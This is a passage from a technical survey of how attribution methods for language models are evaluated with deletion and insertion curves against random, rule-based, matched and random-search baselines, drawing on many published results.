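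An older study avoided that training. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, replaced 20 to 100% of the tokens in ordinary text with random ones and ran the corrupted text through OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Perplexity on this text mostly fell as model size increased, at every level of corruption, even when all the tokens were random. They had expected it to rise. They suggest that larger models are better at matching their predictions to the context, even if the context is random.

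The models in this family share a tokenizer and training data, so their perplexities are comparable. But Xia and colleagues report the perplexity of the corrupted text, not how much the corruption raised it. If corruption raised a small model's perplexity from 25 to 1,000 and a large model's from 8 to 500, the large model would have the lower perplexity on corrupted text but the larger increase in log perplexity, 4.1 against 3.7. The models also had to predict the random tokens themselves, whereas a deletion curve scores the same intact output throughout.

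### When size does not predict the damage

*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested the removal of much longer pieces of text than single tokens. Its eight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, completed tasks over several turns by calling software tools, and wrote out their reasoning before each action. One condition deleted all the reasoning from earlier turns but kept the actions and their results.

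The three models with 32 billion parameters had very different results. Baichuan-M2's success rate fell from 51.8% to 0.5%, while GLM-Z1 lost 1.3 points and Qwen3 gained 0.2. Size made little difference among the three Qwen3 models, which gained 0.5 points at 8B, 3.1 at 14B and 0.2 at 32B. But in the GLM family, the 9B model lost 16.5 points, far more than the 32B model.

A model can still succeed at a task after part of its input is deleted, because it can make up for the loss. On one task, the 8B Qwen3 model reached the right result after the deletion but needed 410 tool calls instead of 6. A deletion curve measures the probability of a fixed output, so the model cannot compensate in this way. The results are still a reason not to generalise from size alone, since models with the same number of parameters can depend on the same part of their input to very different degrees.

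### What two sizes can show

Two sizes per family, all between 1 and 4 billion parameters, cannot establish a scaling law, because a power law fits any two points exactly. For the random drop with zero vectors, the fitted exponents would range from −0.11 for Llama on LAMBADA to −0.59 for Gemma on the translations. Extrapolating to 70 billion parameters gives a drop of 0.16 with the first exponent and 0.03 with the second. The two models in a family may also differ in the amount of training text and other training details, so size may not explain even the direction of the change.

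There is little evidence from larger models. In the count-matched soft test of *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, random masking changed the output of Llama-3.1-70B less on average (0.377) than it changed the outputs of the two smaller models (0.499 and 0.779). This agrees with the trend in *Jacobian Scopes*, but one of the smaller models belongs to a different family, and only the 70B model had its weights compressed to 4 bits.

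A better test would use one family with many sizes, such as Qwen2.5, and score the same outputs on the same texts. It would also use the same random orderings for every size, so that chance variation in the orderings affects all the models alike. For at least two removal operations, it would report the log-probability on the full and emptied prompts and the drop at each removal share. The random curve requires only forward passes. With 1,000 texts, ten orderings and three removal shares, that is 30,000 passes per model and removal operation, which is feasible even at 72 billion parameters.

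## Which methods have beaten random selection and why some fall below it

Few published tests are that large. Most report one random baseline alongside the attribution methods, often without stating how many random orderings it averages. Even so, some kinds of method beat chance much more reliably than others.

### Integrated Gradients on OLMoE

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* tests Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. The model answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. For every answer token, the method scored the whole preceding context, including the answer so far. The test covered 12 positions and compared the areas under the deletion and insertion curves with those from five random orderings. Integrated Gradients beat the random orderings on 91% of the answer tokens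 under deletion and 78% under insertion.

An arbitrary ordering would beat the average of five random ones about half the time. The exact rate depends on how the areas are distributed. In the additive four-token example, only 42% of orders beat the random mean. Answer tokens from the same question are not independent, but even if each question counted as a single win or loss, the standard error would be at most 4.6 points, and 78% would still be at least six standard errors above 50%. For a single answer token, five draws provide little evidence because the smallest possible p-value is 1/6.

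Some of the wins counted in these percentages may have nothing to do with evidence. Chat-template tokens received 36% of the total attribution, much of it on the token that marks the start of the text. The paper's rules seem to allow these tokens to be removed, so some of the early drops may come from breaking the prompt's format. The main text does not specify how tokens are removed. Repeating the test on the question's words alone would show how much of the advantage remains.

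### Other papers with a random row

*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) made an early comparison on text generators, and *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of test to newer models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary deletion and insertion instead. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) kept only the highest-scored tokens in order to shorten prompts. *TABSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) scored the fields of table rows written out as text.

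| Study | Models | Tasks | Removal operation | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Shan | six GPT and OPT models, 350M to 6.7B | word agreement, story questions, biographies | zero embeddings with a probability set by the scores | not given |
| Ghasemi Madani and colleagues | six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, 0.5B to 9B | facts, word agreement, biographies | the same | not given in the main text |
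| Jantsch and colleagues | five main models, 4B to 32B | facts, reading comprehension, film reviews | zero embeddings | a single run |
| Raiyan and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini | film reviews, questions, summaries, maths | cut tokens out | not given |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | a fine-tuned 8B DeepSeek model | income and heart disease | cut whole fields out | apparently one ordering |

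Other comparisons leave out the random row altogether, including those of Edin and colleagues and Møller and colleagues.

### Results by type of method

Jantsch and colleagues report the broadest test of ordinary deletion and insertion. They zero the embeddings of the highest-scored tokens, or of all the others, and record the probability of the correct next token. They use three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, IMDb, and Known 1000, which is a set of short factual prompts. On SQuAD 2.0 and IMDb, they remove only tokens in the passage or review. The next table shows how often each method had a better area under the curve than random selection across 11 combinations of model and dataset.

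| Method | Type | Better on deletion | Better on insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | decomposition | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Mean attention | attention | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Last-layer attention | attention | 10 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Attention rollout | attention | 6 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Input times gradient | gradient | 9 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
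| Plain gradients | gradient | 9 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| DePass | decomposition | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Information Flow Routes | signal tracing | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Decomposition methods split the network's computation into contributions from each token. Layer-wise Target Propagation, the paper's own method, passes the target word's output direction backwards through the network. Attention rollout multiplies attention weights across layers, and Information Flow Routes traces how strongly each token feeds into later internal states. The table omits one Information Flow Routes result because its printed figures do not add up.

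The counts don't distinguish narrow wins from wide ones, and the paper gives no error bars. For example, Integrated Gradients lost to random selection on insertion by 49.99 to 50.00 on one dataset. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, was also the hardest for the older methods, and only mean attention, last-layer attention and the paper's own method beat random selection on both tests there. Gradient methods have an uneven record elsewhere too. They account for ten of the twelve results clearly below chance in the ICE study, but in *Jacobian Scopes* the best method beat random removal every time.

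A high total score can also be misleading without the random baseline. Jantsch and colleagues subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, so a higher total is better. A random ordering should score about zero, because its two expected curves mirror each other. On SQuAD its totals run from 0.05 to 1.75, but on Known 1000 they run from 6.7 to 9.8. Known 1000's short prompts may explain this, since rounding up a share of eight or ten tokens increases the number removed in the deletion test and the number kept in the insertion test. Input times gradient scored 8.69 on Known 1000 with Llama-3.1-8B, only slightly above random selection's 8.56.

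Last-layer attention did slightly worse than random selection in *Noiser* but much better than it in tests by Jantsch and colleagues. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani and colleagues report the logarithm of the ratio between each method's score and the random score, so zero is chance level. On Known 1000, last-layer attention averaged −0.04 and rollout −0.03. Jantsch and colleagues used the same dataset and a similar Llama model, and last-layer attention had a deletion area of 5.3 against 14.2 for random selection, where lower is better.

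The results probably differ because the tests do. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use the soft metrics, in which the size of the scores determines how many tokens are kept. Attention often puts most of its weight on the start-of-text token, which leaves tiny scores for the rest. A soft comprehensiveness test then removes very few of the other tokens, even if attention ranks them well. Jantsch and colleagues exclude special tokens and remove a fixed number, so only the order matters. Unequal counts can't explain every failure on soft metrics, since some methods did worse than random scores on π-Soft-NC, which equalises the counts.

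Across all three datasets in *Noiser*, 21 of the 180 results are below random, and 17 of those come from last-layer attention and rollout. Occlusion, which hides tokens and records how the model's output changes, never scored below random. The paper's own method, also called Noiser, adds noise to one embedding at a time and never scored below random either. On one dataset, eight of the ten methods have identical scores for two sizes of Gemma, which is probably a copying error.

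Zhao and Shan use a similar scale and also test each result for significance. The seven older methods they tested were significantly better than random in about half of the comparisons on comprehensiveness but only a fifth of those on sufficiency. ReAGent, which replaces random groups of tokens with another model's guesses and updates the tokens' importance scores after each replacement, beat random in every comparison. Its largest result was 7.6, or about 1,900 times the random score if the scale uses natural logarithms. The random score must have been almost zero in that case, so the ratio is large partly because the random control barely affected the model.

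*FRUGALPROMPT* scores tokens with a small BERT model instead of the larger model that reads the shortened prompt. The results therefore show whether the chosen tokens are useful for the task, not whether the scores are faithful to the larger model. The table shows o3-mini's accuracy with 60% of the tokens kept. The paper gives two random results for each task.

| Tokens kept | Film reviews | Maths problems |
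|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored by GlobEnc | 0.941 | 0.462 |
| Highest-scored by DecompX | 0.727 | 0.679 |
| Random | 0.893 and 0.901 | 0.103 and 0.114 |
| Lowest-scored by GlobEnc | 0.760 | 0.028 |
| Lowest-scored by DecompX | 0.755 | 0.021 |

DecompX beat random selection by about 57 points on maths but lost to it by about 17 points on film reviews. A method's success on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another, even with the same model and removal operation.

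Chaudhary and colleagues describe their method as significantly more faithful than random removal, but they show the deletion curves only as plots, with no error bars or significance test.

### Why deletion and insertion can disagree

The same ranking can succeed on one test and fail on the other. In the redundant four-token case, the order A, C, D, B had the worst possible deletion area but the best possible insertion area.

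The joint case, where the score requires both tokens, reverses this. Deleting A immediately drops the score to 0, so the deletion curve is 4, 0, 0, 0, 0. Its area of 4 is the best possible and beats the random average of 6.67. On insertion, the score stays at 0 after A is restored until B returns at the last step. The curve is 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, and its area of 4 is the worst possible.

Jantsch and colleagues found that the same method can beat random selection on one measure and fall below it on another. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, Information Flow Routes had a deletion area of 91.6, worse than the 84.4 for random selection, but an insertion area of 91.1, better than the random 85.9. Reviewers usually repeat their verdict in several ways, so the tokens a method selects may be enough to support the prediction, while removing them still leaves plenty of other evidence for it.

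Plain gradients show the opposite pattern, beating random selection nine times on deletion and twice on insertion. On SQuAD with Llama-2-7B, their deletion area was 16.9 against 23.7 for random selection, and their insertion area was 15.6 against 25.0. Their top-ranked tokens may be parts of phrases that the model needs in full, or tokens whose removal damages the text without removing much evidence. Restoring each top token's neighbours as well would help distinguish these explanations, because the model's output should recover only in the first case.

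OLMoE's lower win rate on insertion could have the same cause. Insertion also begins with a badly damaged prompt, so the model's early responses may be erratic.

### Finding the cause of a bad result

A result at or below chance can have causes that call for opposite remedies, and the deletion area alone does not distinguish them.

**Signs.** Suppose that, in log-odds, A adds 3 to the score, B adds 2, C subtracts 4 and D has no effect. Ranking by absolute value removes C first, which raises the score from 1 to 5. The deletion area is then 8, far worse than the random average of 2.5, while ranking by signed value gives −9. TabSHAP could have a similar problem, because its scores measure how far the class probabilities move in either direction, while its deletion curve tracks only the predicted class. Rerunning the curve with signed scores would test for this, and the ranking could also be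 reversed in case the sort order was wrong. If the tokens' effects are additive, the reversed ranking beats random by exactly as much as the original ranking lost to it.

On film reviews, both the highest-scored and the lowest-scored tokens from DecompX did worse than random ones, so reversing its ranking would not bring it above the baseline. Its scores are signed, so they may measure support for one fixed class. If so, keeping only the highest-scored or only the lowest-scored tokens would leave one-sided evidence, and the errors would fall mostly on reviews of one class.

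The F1 scores in the paper fit this explanation. F1 for a class accounts for both the reviews missed and the reviews wrongly assigned to it. If the reviews split evenly between positive and negative and the reported F1 averages both classes, it would equal accuracy when errors are spread evenly. For the lowest-scored 60%, accuracy is 0.755. F1 would be 0.739 if every error were in one class, and the reported F1 is 0.740. For the highest-scored 60% on Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the same calculation gives 0.687, and the reported F1 is 0.690. Separate accuracies for positive and negative reviews would confirm the explanation. GlobEnc uses vector lengths, which have no sign, and did not have this problem.

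A method may give its highest ranks to tokens that carry little content, such as function words and the start token. To check for this, one can list the kinds of token it ranks highest, exclude the suspect kinds from both the ranking and the random draws, and run the curves again. An improvement relative to random would show that the method had ranked the remaining tokens well. Jantsch and colleagues had already excluded special tokens, so the start token cannot fully explain rollout's failures in their tests. On insertion, rollout did worse than random in all five tests on Known 1000 but better in all four on SQuAD, where only the passage could be removed. Plotting rollout's average score by position would show whether it favours one end of the prompt over the words that matter.

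Removing a key token can appear harmless if the token is redundant with another. One way to check is to remove the top-ranked token together with each of the other tokens in turn. If removing a pair causes a larger drop than the sum of the drops from removing each token alone, the two are at least partly redundant. In the redundant four-token case, removing A or B alone causes no drop, while removing both causes a drop of 4. Raiyan and colleagues state the reverse, that removing two redundant tokens may hurt less than the sum of the separate removals. Their description fits tokens that the model needs together, where removing either or both causes a drop of 4.

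In ROAR, a 2019 remove-and-retrain test on image classifiers, several common methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than random pixel selection. Images also contain redundant evidence, so the retrained classifier can learn from what is left, such as neighbouring pixels of the same object. The methods therefore did not remove uniquely useful information, but the original classifier may still have relied on the pixels they chose.

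**Sometimes the output hardly depends on the input.** When random tokens in film reviews were zeroed, Llama-3.1-8B kept an average of about 84% of its original probability. Either the reviews are highly redundant or the model would favour the same answer without reading them. Running the model on the emptied review would show which. The same test would help explain a result in *FRUGALPROMPT*, where o3-mini classified 91% of reviews correctly from the 80% of tokens that GlobEnc scored lowest. Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the test data in training, but acknowledge that the models could also simply be robust to missing words.

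**The removal operation can swamp the signal.** When the output doesn't depend on the input, the highest-first, lowest-first and random curves all stay flat. When removal itself damages the output, all three fall steeply together, as may have happened with padding tokens on the smaller Gemma model. Repeating the test with a gentler operation can show whether the curves separate.

Disturbing the input too much can also degrade the attribution scores. Noiser limits its noise to an amount that does not change the prediction when added to even the most sensitive token. When the noise was not scaled this way, Noiser's average evaluation score on Known 1000 fell from 1.81 to 1.09.

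### What the impossibility theorems cover

A theoretical result also compares attribution methods with chance, but with a different kind of guess from random token selection. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and on a reference input. It is linear if its scores for a model that is a sum of simpler functions equal the sums of its scores for those functions.

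The theorems show that, for a sufficiently flexible class of models, no test based on such methods' scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing on certain questions about a model. One is how someone should change an input to get a better outcome, which is called algorithmic recourse. Another is whether the model relies on a spurious feature, one that it should ignore.

A person can't tell from a complete method's score whether increasing a feature will raise or lower the output. Suppose two models each have one feature, with a reference value of 0 and a real value of 1. Between those values, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises from 0 to 1.2 at a feature value of 0.8, then falls back to 1. A complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both models. But a small further increase in the feature raises the first model's output and, if the trend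 continues, lowers the second's.

It does predict what happens if the feature returns to its reference value, since both outputs fall by 1. A deletion curve measures the effect of this kind of large change, so a method can fail at recourse and still beat random deletion. Beating random deletion on OLMoE does not refute the theorems either, because they establish that the method will fail on some models for the tasks they cover, and the OLMoE result is for one model on a different task.

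Integrated Gradients was not complete on OLMoE in practice, meaning that its scores did not sum to the change in output. The median mismatch ranged from 47% to 121%, depending on the number of integration steps. The mismatch arose mainly because the model switched experts along the path from the blank input to the real one. *The Attribution Contract* concludes that the theorems do not apply in this case.

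The method may still be unsuitable for recourse even though the theorems do not cover it. Completeness is also a weak predictor of success at deletion. Across answer tokens, the completeness mismatch had a correlation of only −0.26 with the gap over random selection on deletion and −0.22 on insertion. Someone can measure the effect of a small change to an input by making that change and running the model again.

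## Whether uniform random selection is too easy to beat

Integrated Gradients beat random orderings on 91% of OLMoE's answer tokens under deletion, but a rule that doesn't use the model at all might also have beaten random orderings on many of those tokens.

The objection to uniform random selection is that a rule based on the text alone will beat it. In almost any text, some kinds of token, such as recent tokens and content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers), matter more to the prediction than others, and a rule can pick these without using the model. An attribution method that beats uniform random selection may only be following such a rule, so its success doesn't show that its scores depend on what the model computes.

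The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrower than it sounds. A deletion curve tests whether a ranking fits the model, regardless of how the ranking was produced. If a model relies on content words, a rule that ranks them first is partly right about that model. But the rule will miss exceptions, such as a classifier that has learned to rely on a punctuation mark, and finding exceptions is one of the main reasons to use an attribution method.

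### How much recent tokens matter

*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a model with 490 million parameters that reads up to 8,192 tokens of a book at once. Giving the model more than the previous 2,000 tokens hardly improved its perplexity, and shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 distant tokens had little overall effect. Distant text mattered for a few predictions. In one book, changing a heading 2,300 tokens earlier from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V" raised the model's loss on the next chapter number by more than 10.

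Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied tokens that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted correctly and confidently from the full text. They hid everything except the last 32 tokens, then gradually restored earlier text until the model was right and confident again. Between 75 and 80% of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens, even in long reports and book chapters.

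This is an insertion test of the rule "most recent first", but it has no random ordering for comparison. It also leaves out every prediction that the model got wrong or was unsure of. More predictions needed a long context when Vakilian and colleagues required the whole probability distribution to return close to its original shape. Under a strict threshold, predictions for many of the shorter texts needed almost the full text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds that average loss keeps falling as the context grows in all four models tested. The results are compatible if a minority of predictions benefit greatly from distant text.

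They support a recency rule more for insertion than for deletion. Deleting the most recent tokens first may have little effect if earlier text repeats the same evidence, as with the two mentions of France.

Attribution scores also tend to be higher for recent tokens. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025), the highest-scored words for next-word prediction clustered at the end of the context and, in all but one model, also at the beginning. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured the effect inside four models with a method related to Integrated Gradients. They slid a ten-word window along each text so that every word appeared at every position. In early layers, the last two positions had 30 to 40% of the total importance, compared with the 20% they would have had if all positions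 were equally important. In the final layer, almost all the importance was on the last position, but this is nearly inevitable because the model computes its prediction from that position's final state.

Rahimi and colleagues found nearly the same profile when they scrambled the words (correlations above 0.99), so one could estimate the profile once and use it to rank the tokens of any prompt without reading them.

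How well a recency rule works depends on the task. In a reading-comprehension test, the evidence can be anywhere in the passage, so a recency rule may miss it. The rule would probably also do worse than on ordinary prose on the LAMBADA passages and translations in *Jacobian Scopes*, where distant words matter.

### Content words and function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, compared function tokens with content tokens. They chose a content word as the target and replaced all the articles, prepositions or punctuation marks within a certain distance before it with line breaks. As a control, they replaced an equal number of random content tokens. The table gives the number of distances at which the function tokens mattered more to the target's probability than the content tokens did.

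| Tokens replaced | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 7 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Prepositions | 7 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Punctuation | 0 of 20 | 1 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Random content tokens mattered at least as much in 145 of the 186 comparisons. The comparisons overlap, because each larger window contains the smaller ones, and estimates from repeat runs differed by up to a factor of two. A line break also has structural meaning, so it may do damage that a neutral filler would not.

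Prepositions in OPT-1.3B are the clear exception. Replacing prepositions within 50 tokens of the target lowered the target's probability by 0.094, compared with 0.063 for content tokens. Within five tokens, the drop was larger for content tokens (0.126) than for prepositions (0.064). Dangal and Shakya also list the preposition effect at 25 tokens as significant, although their figures show a slightly larger drop for content tokens there. "Content words first" therefore looks like a good rule on average, but not for every model.

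The ICE study offers indirect support for the rule. Basu and Chakraborty found that the gradient rankings that did worse than chance often put function words from the start of the sentence at the top. In four cases they examined, the gradient ranked "a" above words like "gorgeous", and the selected tokens beat none of the random sets under either removal operation. A rule that merely skipped function words would probably have done better.

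### How much of a gap a rule could explain

No published deletion curve for a language model seems to include a rule such as "most recent first" or "rarest word first". The nearest evidence comes from Raiyan and colleagues, who used scores from a small BERT model and beat random selection by a wide margin when o3-mini solved maths problems. They computed the scores without using o3-mini, but BERT is a trained language model, so this is weak evidence about how well a simple rule would perform.

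Part of a method's gap over random selection could come from simply preferring content words. Suppose a prompt has 50 content words and 50 function words, and removing one lowers the output's log-probability by an average of 0.10 for content words and 0.02 for function words. If the effects add up, removing ten random tokens lowers the log-probability by 0.6, and removing ten random content words lowers it by 1.0. If removing a method's top ten tokens lowers it by 1.3, the method's gap over random is 0.7. Of this, 0.4 comes from preferring content words and 0.3 from choosing well among them.

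Word type can explain only a limited advantage over random selection. If the effects of removing tokens add up and none is negative, random draws from a share $q$ of the tokens can lower the score by at most $1/q$ times as much as draws from the whole prompt. When half the tokens are content words, drawing only from those can at most double the drop. The best methods in *Jacobian Scopes* caused drops 3.4 to 7.4 times as large as random removal did with zero vectors, so word type alone is unlikely to explain them. Interactions between tokens can raise the limit, and a rule that also used position or rarity could come closer to the drops these methods caused. However, a win rate of 55 or 60% is small enough for a rule to explain entirely.

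Even a very large gap does not show why a method scored certain tokens highly. *TAME* (2026) gives an example from fine-tuning data rather than prompts. It studies models that start to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow task. Masking the 40% of tokens with the highest attribution scores cut the misbehaviour by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while masking a random 40% did not reduce it.

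Words that express unwarranted certainty were over-represented among the high-scored tokens. In Llama, they were still over-represented, by a median of 86%, when *TAME* compared only tokens that were about equally predictable. In Qwen, the excess shrank to 10%, so those words seem to have scored highly mainly because they were hard to predict. The random mask could not have revealed this, because it matched only the number of tokens.

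### An edge detector as a rival

For images, Tomsett and colleagues did compare four attribution methods with one that does not use the model, an edge detector that scores each pixel by how sharply the colours change around it. The classifier was a small network that sorts photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, and they tested it on 10,000 photographs. They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, replacing them with the dataset's average colour or with random colours. For the chance level, they averaged the scores of 100 random pixel orderings.

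Removing the highest-scored pixels first gave the edge detector a low rank, as it should. Input times gradient did best when the average colour replaced the removed pixels, and SHAP did best when random colours replaced them.

Removing the lowest-scored pixels first, which should leave the prediction intact if the method is good, reversed the ranking. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, which gives only positive scores, did best. SHAP was third and input times gradient last, and both did worse than random removal.

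Tomsett and colleagues identify two likely causes. Edge-like maps give their lowest scores to flat patches of colour, where replacing a few pixels removes little information. SHAP and input times gradient give negative scores to pixels that seem to count against the predicted class, so removing the lowest-scoring pixels first removes these before the irrelevant ones. SHAP and input times gradient both beat random removal on the 1,600 photographs that the network classified with at most 80% confidence. But the network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the photographs, and the negative scores seem to have been misleading for those.

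A rule that uses no information about the model can therefore outscore real attribution methods, though here it did so in only one direction of the test. The result comes from one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an example of what can go wrong. They recommend that designers of a metric check how someone could game it.

A rule may pass a lowest-first deletion test on text about as easily. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), deleting the words with the lowest gradient scores first did less harm than random deletion, because most of those words had scores of zero and no effect on the classifier. A rule that deleted "the" and "of" first might have done as well.

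### Controls that test narrower claims

Several controls are harder to beat than uniform random selection, or at least different from it, and each tests its own claim.

| Control | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Uniform random tokens | the ranking fits the model better than chance |
| Random tokens of the same type or from the same part of the text | the method chooses well among similar tokens |
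| A fixed rule, such as "rarest word first" | the method does better than that rule, which needs no access to the model |
| The same method's ranking from a model with random weights | the ranking depends on what the model learned |
| Random search | the method finds better token sets than an equal number of guesses |

A fixed-rule baseline adds the least computation, since it produces one ordering per text and needs no repeated draws. *AttriBoT* (2024) scores whole sources in a prompt instead of tokens. It includes a fixed-rule baseline that ranks the sources by how closely their meaning matches the response, as measured by a separate small model.

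*Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a way to choose matched random tokens, though for a different kind of experiment. It studies which categories of word a classifier can recognise from a small model's internal weights. As a control, it replaces the tokens in a category with random ones of similar frequency and length that also match on properties such as whether they begin with a space and whether they are words, digits or punctuation. If no token meets these criteria, the study relaxes them.

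That study can draw matches from a model's whole vocabulary, but a deletion test has to draw them from the same prompt, where close matches soon run out. If a method picks $k$ of the $m$ tokens in a group, a random draw of $k$ tokens from that group includes $k^2/m$ of the method's picks on average. When the method picks three of four tokens, the control includes an average of 2.25 of those three, so even a perfect choice can hardly beat the control. It is safer to match on one or two broad properties, such as whether a token is a content word and which quarter of the passage it comes from.

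A paper should say which properties its control leaves unmatched. Achara and colleagues do this for their test on medical exam questions, stating that the control matches the removal operation and the number of tokens, but not meaning, position or whether a token belongs to the question or to the answer options. A random draw in their test could also repeat a token or select the top-ranked token itself.

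The advantage Achara and colleagues found means that the top-ranked token affects the model's uncertainty more than a typical eligible token does. A random word from the relevant answer option might have affected it as much. They therefore claim only that the model is sensitive to zeroing the top-ranked tokens, not that their method recovers clinical evidence.

### Attributions from a model with random weights

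An attribution method can favour certain tokens because of its formula or the model's architecture. Suppose each token in an untrained model spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the first token then receives 7.5 times as much attention in total as the 51st. A method that ranks tokens by the attention they receive would rank them in the order they appear in the prompt.

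To measure how much such tendencies contribute, a researcher can run the method on a copy of the model with random weights and use the resulting ranking to delete tokens from the trained model's prompt. If the deletion curve is as good as the one from the trained model's own attributions, what the model learned did not improve the ranking. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a variant that trains the copy on shuffled labels, which gives it realistic weights but no genuine connection between texts and labels.

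The usual weight-randomisation check, which compares the two sets of scores directly, is hard to interpret. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites evidence that the scores can stay similar because the structure of the input survives the randomisation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can be sensitive to the weights and still fail the check. It mentions that Integrated Gradients fails when the comparison ignores the signs of the scores but passes when it keeps them. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that removal-based methods passed reliably on tabular data and images. A deletion curve compares the two rankings by their effect on the model, so it doesn't require choosing a similarity measure.

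### Random search at equal cost

Random search draws many random token sets, runs the model on each and keeps the set with the best score. It is far harder to beat than the average random set. A token set would have to beat 99.93% of all sets of its size to have an even chance against the best of 1,000 draws, and one that beats only 99% would almost certainly lose.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal compared random search with Integrated Gradients, LIME and several search algorithms. They tested BERT classifiers on six datasets, using 500 texts and ten trained models per dataset. Every method had the same limit on forward and backward passes, typically 1,000 per explanation. They removed tokens by blocking attention to them, and in datasets that pair a query with a document, they always left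 the query intact.

The paper's own method, parallel local search, splits its budget over ten searches. Each starts from a random set, tries neighbouring sets one at a time and moves only when the score improves. The table gives comprehensiveness scores for ordinarily trained models, in percentage points. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Random search | Parallel local search |
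|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.0 | 82.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| BoolQ | 16.8 | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 26.5 | 47.6 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| FEVER | 17.8 | 33.9 | 32.5 | 37.7 |
| MultiRC | 15.5 | 39.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Its largest lead was 17.0 points, on BoolQ. The 20.8 points reported in the paper's introduction is its lead over LIME on the same dataset. On SNLI it beat random search by only 0.6 points, probably because the texts are short enough for 1,000 random sets to include some that are nearly optimal.

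The main results cover five datasets, two metrics and two ways of training the classifier. Integrated Gradients did worse than random search in all 20 combinations. LIME did worse on sufficiency in nine of ten combinations, by up to 21.5 points, but did better on comprehensiveness in seven of ten.

These losses do not mean that Integrated Gradients or LIME did worse than chance, because random search runs the model on every draw and selects sets using the same metric that is later used to evaluate them. It can also choose a new set for each size and metric, while an attribution method has to use one ranking throughout. A method that loses to random search may still have accurate scores, but random search is the better choice for someone who only wants a small set of tokens that preserves or destroys the prediction.

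The comparison also depends on the compute budget. Plain gradients need one forward and one backward pass. With two passes, random search could test only two sets of tokens, and beating the better of two random sets is not much harder than beating one.

Some of random search's success may come from testing the model on texts with missing tokens, which are unlike its training data. Hase and colleagues therefore trained a second group of classifiers on texts with random tokens missing. On BoolQ, random search's comprehensiveness then fell from 55.8 to 31.6 and LIME's from 52.0 to 36.3, which put LIME ahead. Parallel local search still scored highest, at 47.8.

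### The case for uniform random selection

Uniform random selection needs no list of function words, no table of word frequencies and no decision about how close a match has to be. A researcher therefore can't adjust it, deliberately or not, until a favoured method wins. Its expected curve can also be calculated with a formula from only the sizes of the token groups that affect the output. A matched control's expected curve also depends on the kinds of token in each group.

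Uniform random selection also makes papers easier to compare. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* used random word deletion as a reference in 2016, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* included a random row in its deletion and insertion tests ten years later. Their numbers are comparable only if the removal operation and the texts also match, but "random" means the same thing in both. A baseline such as "rarest word first" can differ between papers because it depends on the texts used to count the words.

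Matching can also remove real signal. Suppose a model uses only the last ten tokens of a prompt, and a method correctly ranks those ten highest. A control that draws tokens from the same positions would delete the same ten tokens, so the gap between the method and the control would be zero despite the perfect ranking. Similarly, if a model relies on content words, matching on word type removes the advantage a method gains by ranking those words highest. A method that shows no gap over a matched control may still have correct scores, but they add nothing to what position or word type already shows.

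Uniform random selection is a fair baseline for testing whether a ranking fits the model better than chance, but it is too easy to beat to show that the method reveals more than a reader could guess from the text. Showing that requires a fixed rule for selecting tokens, or a matched control, on the same plot.
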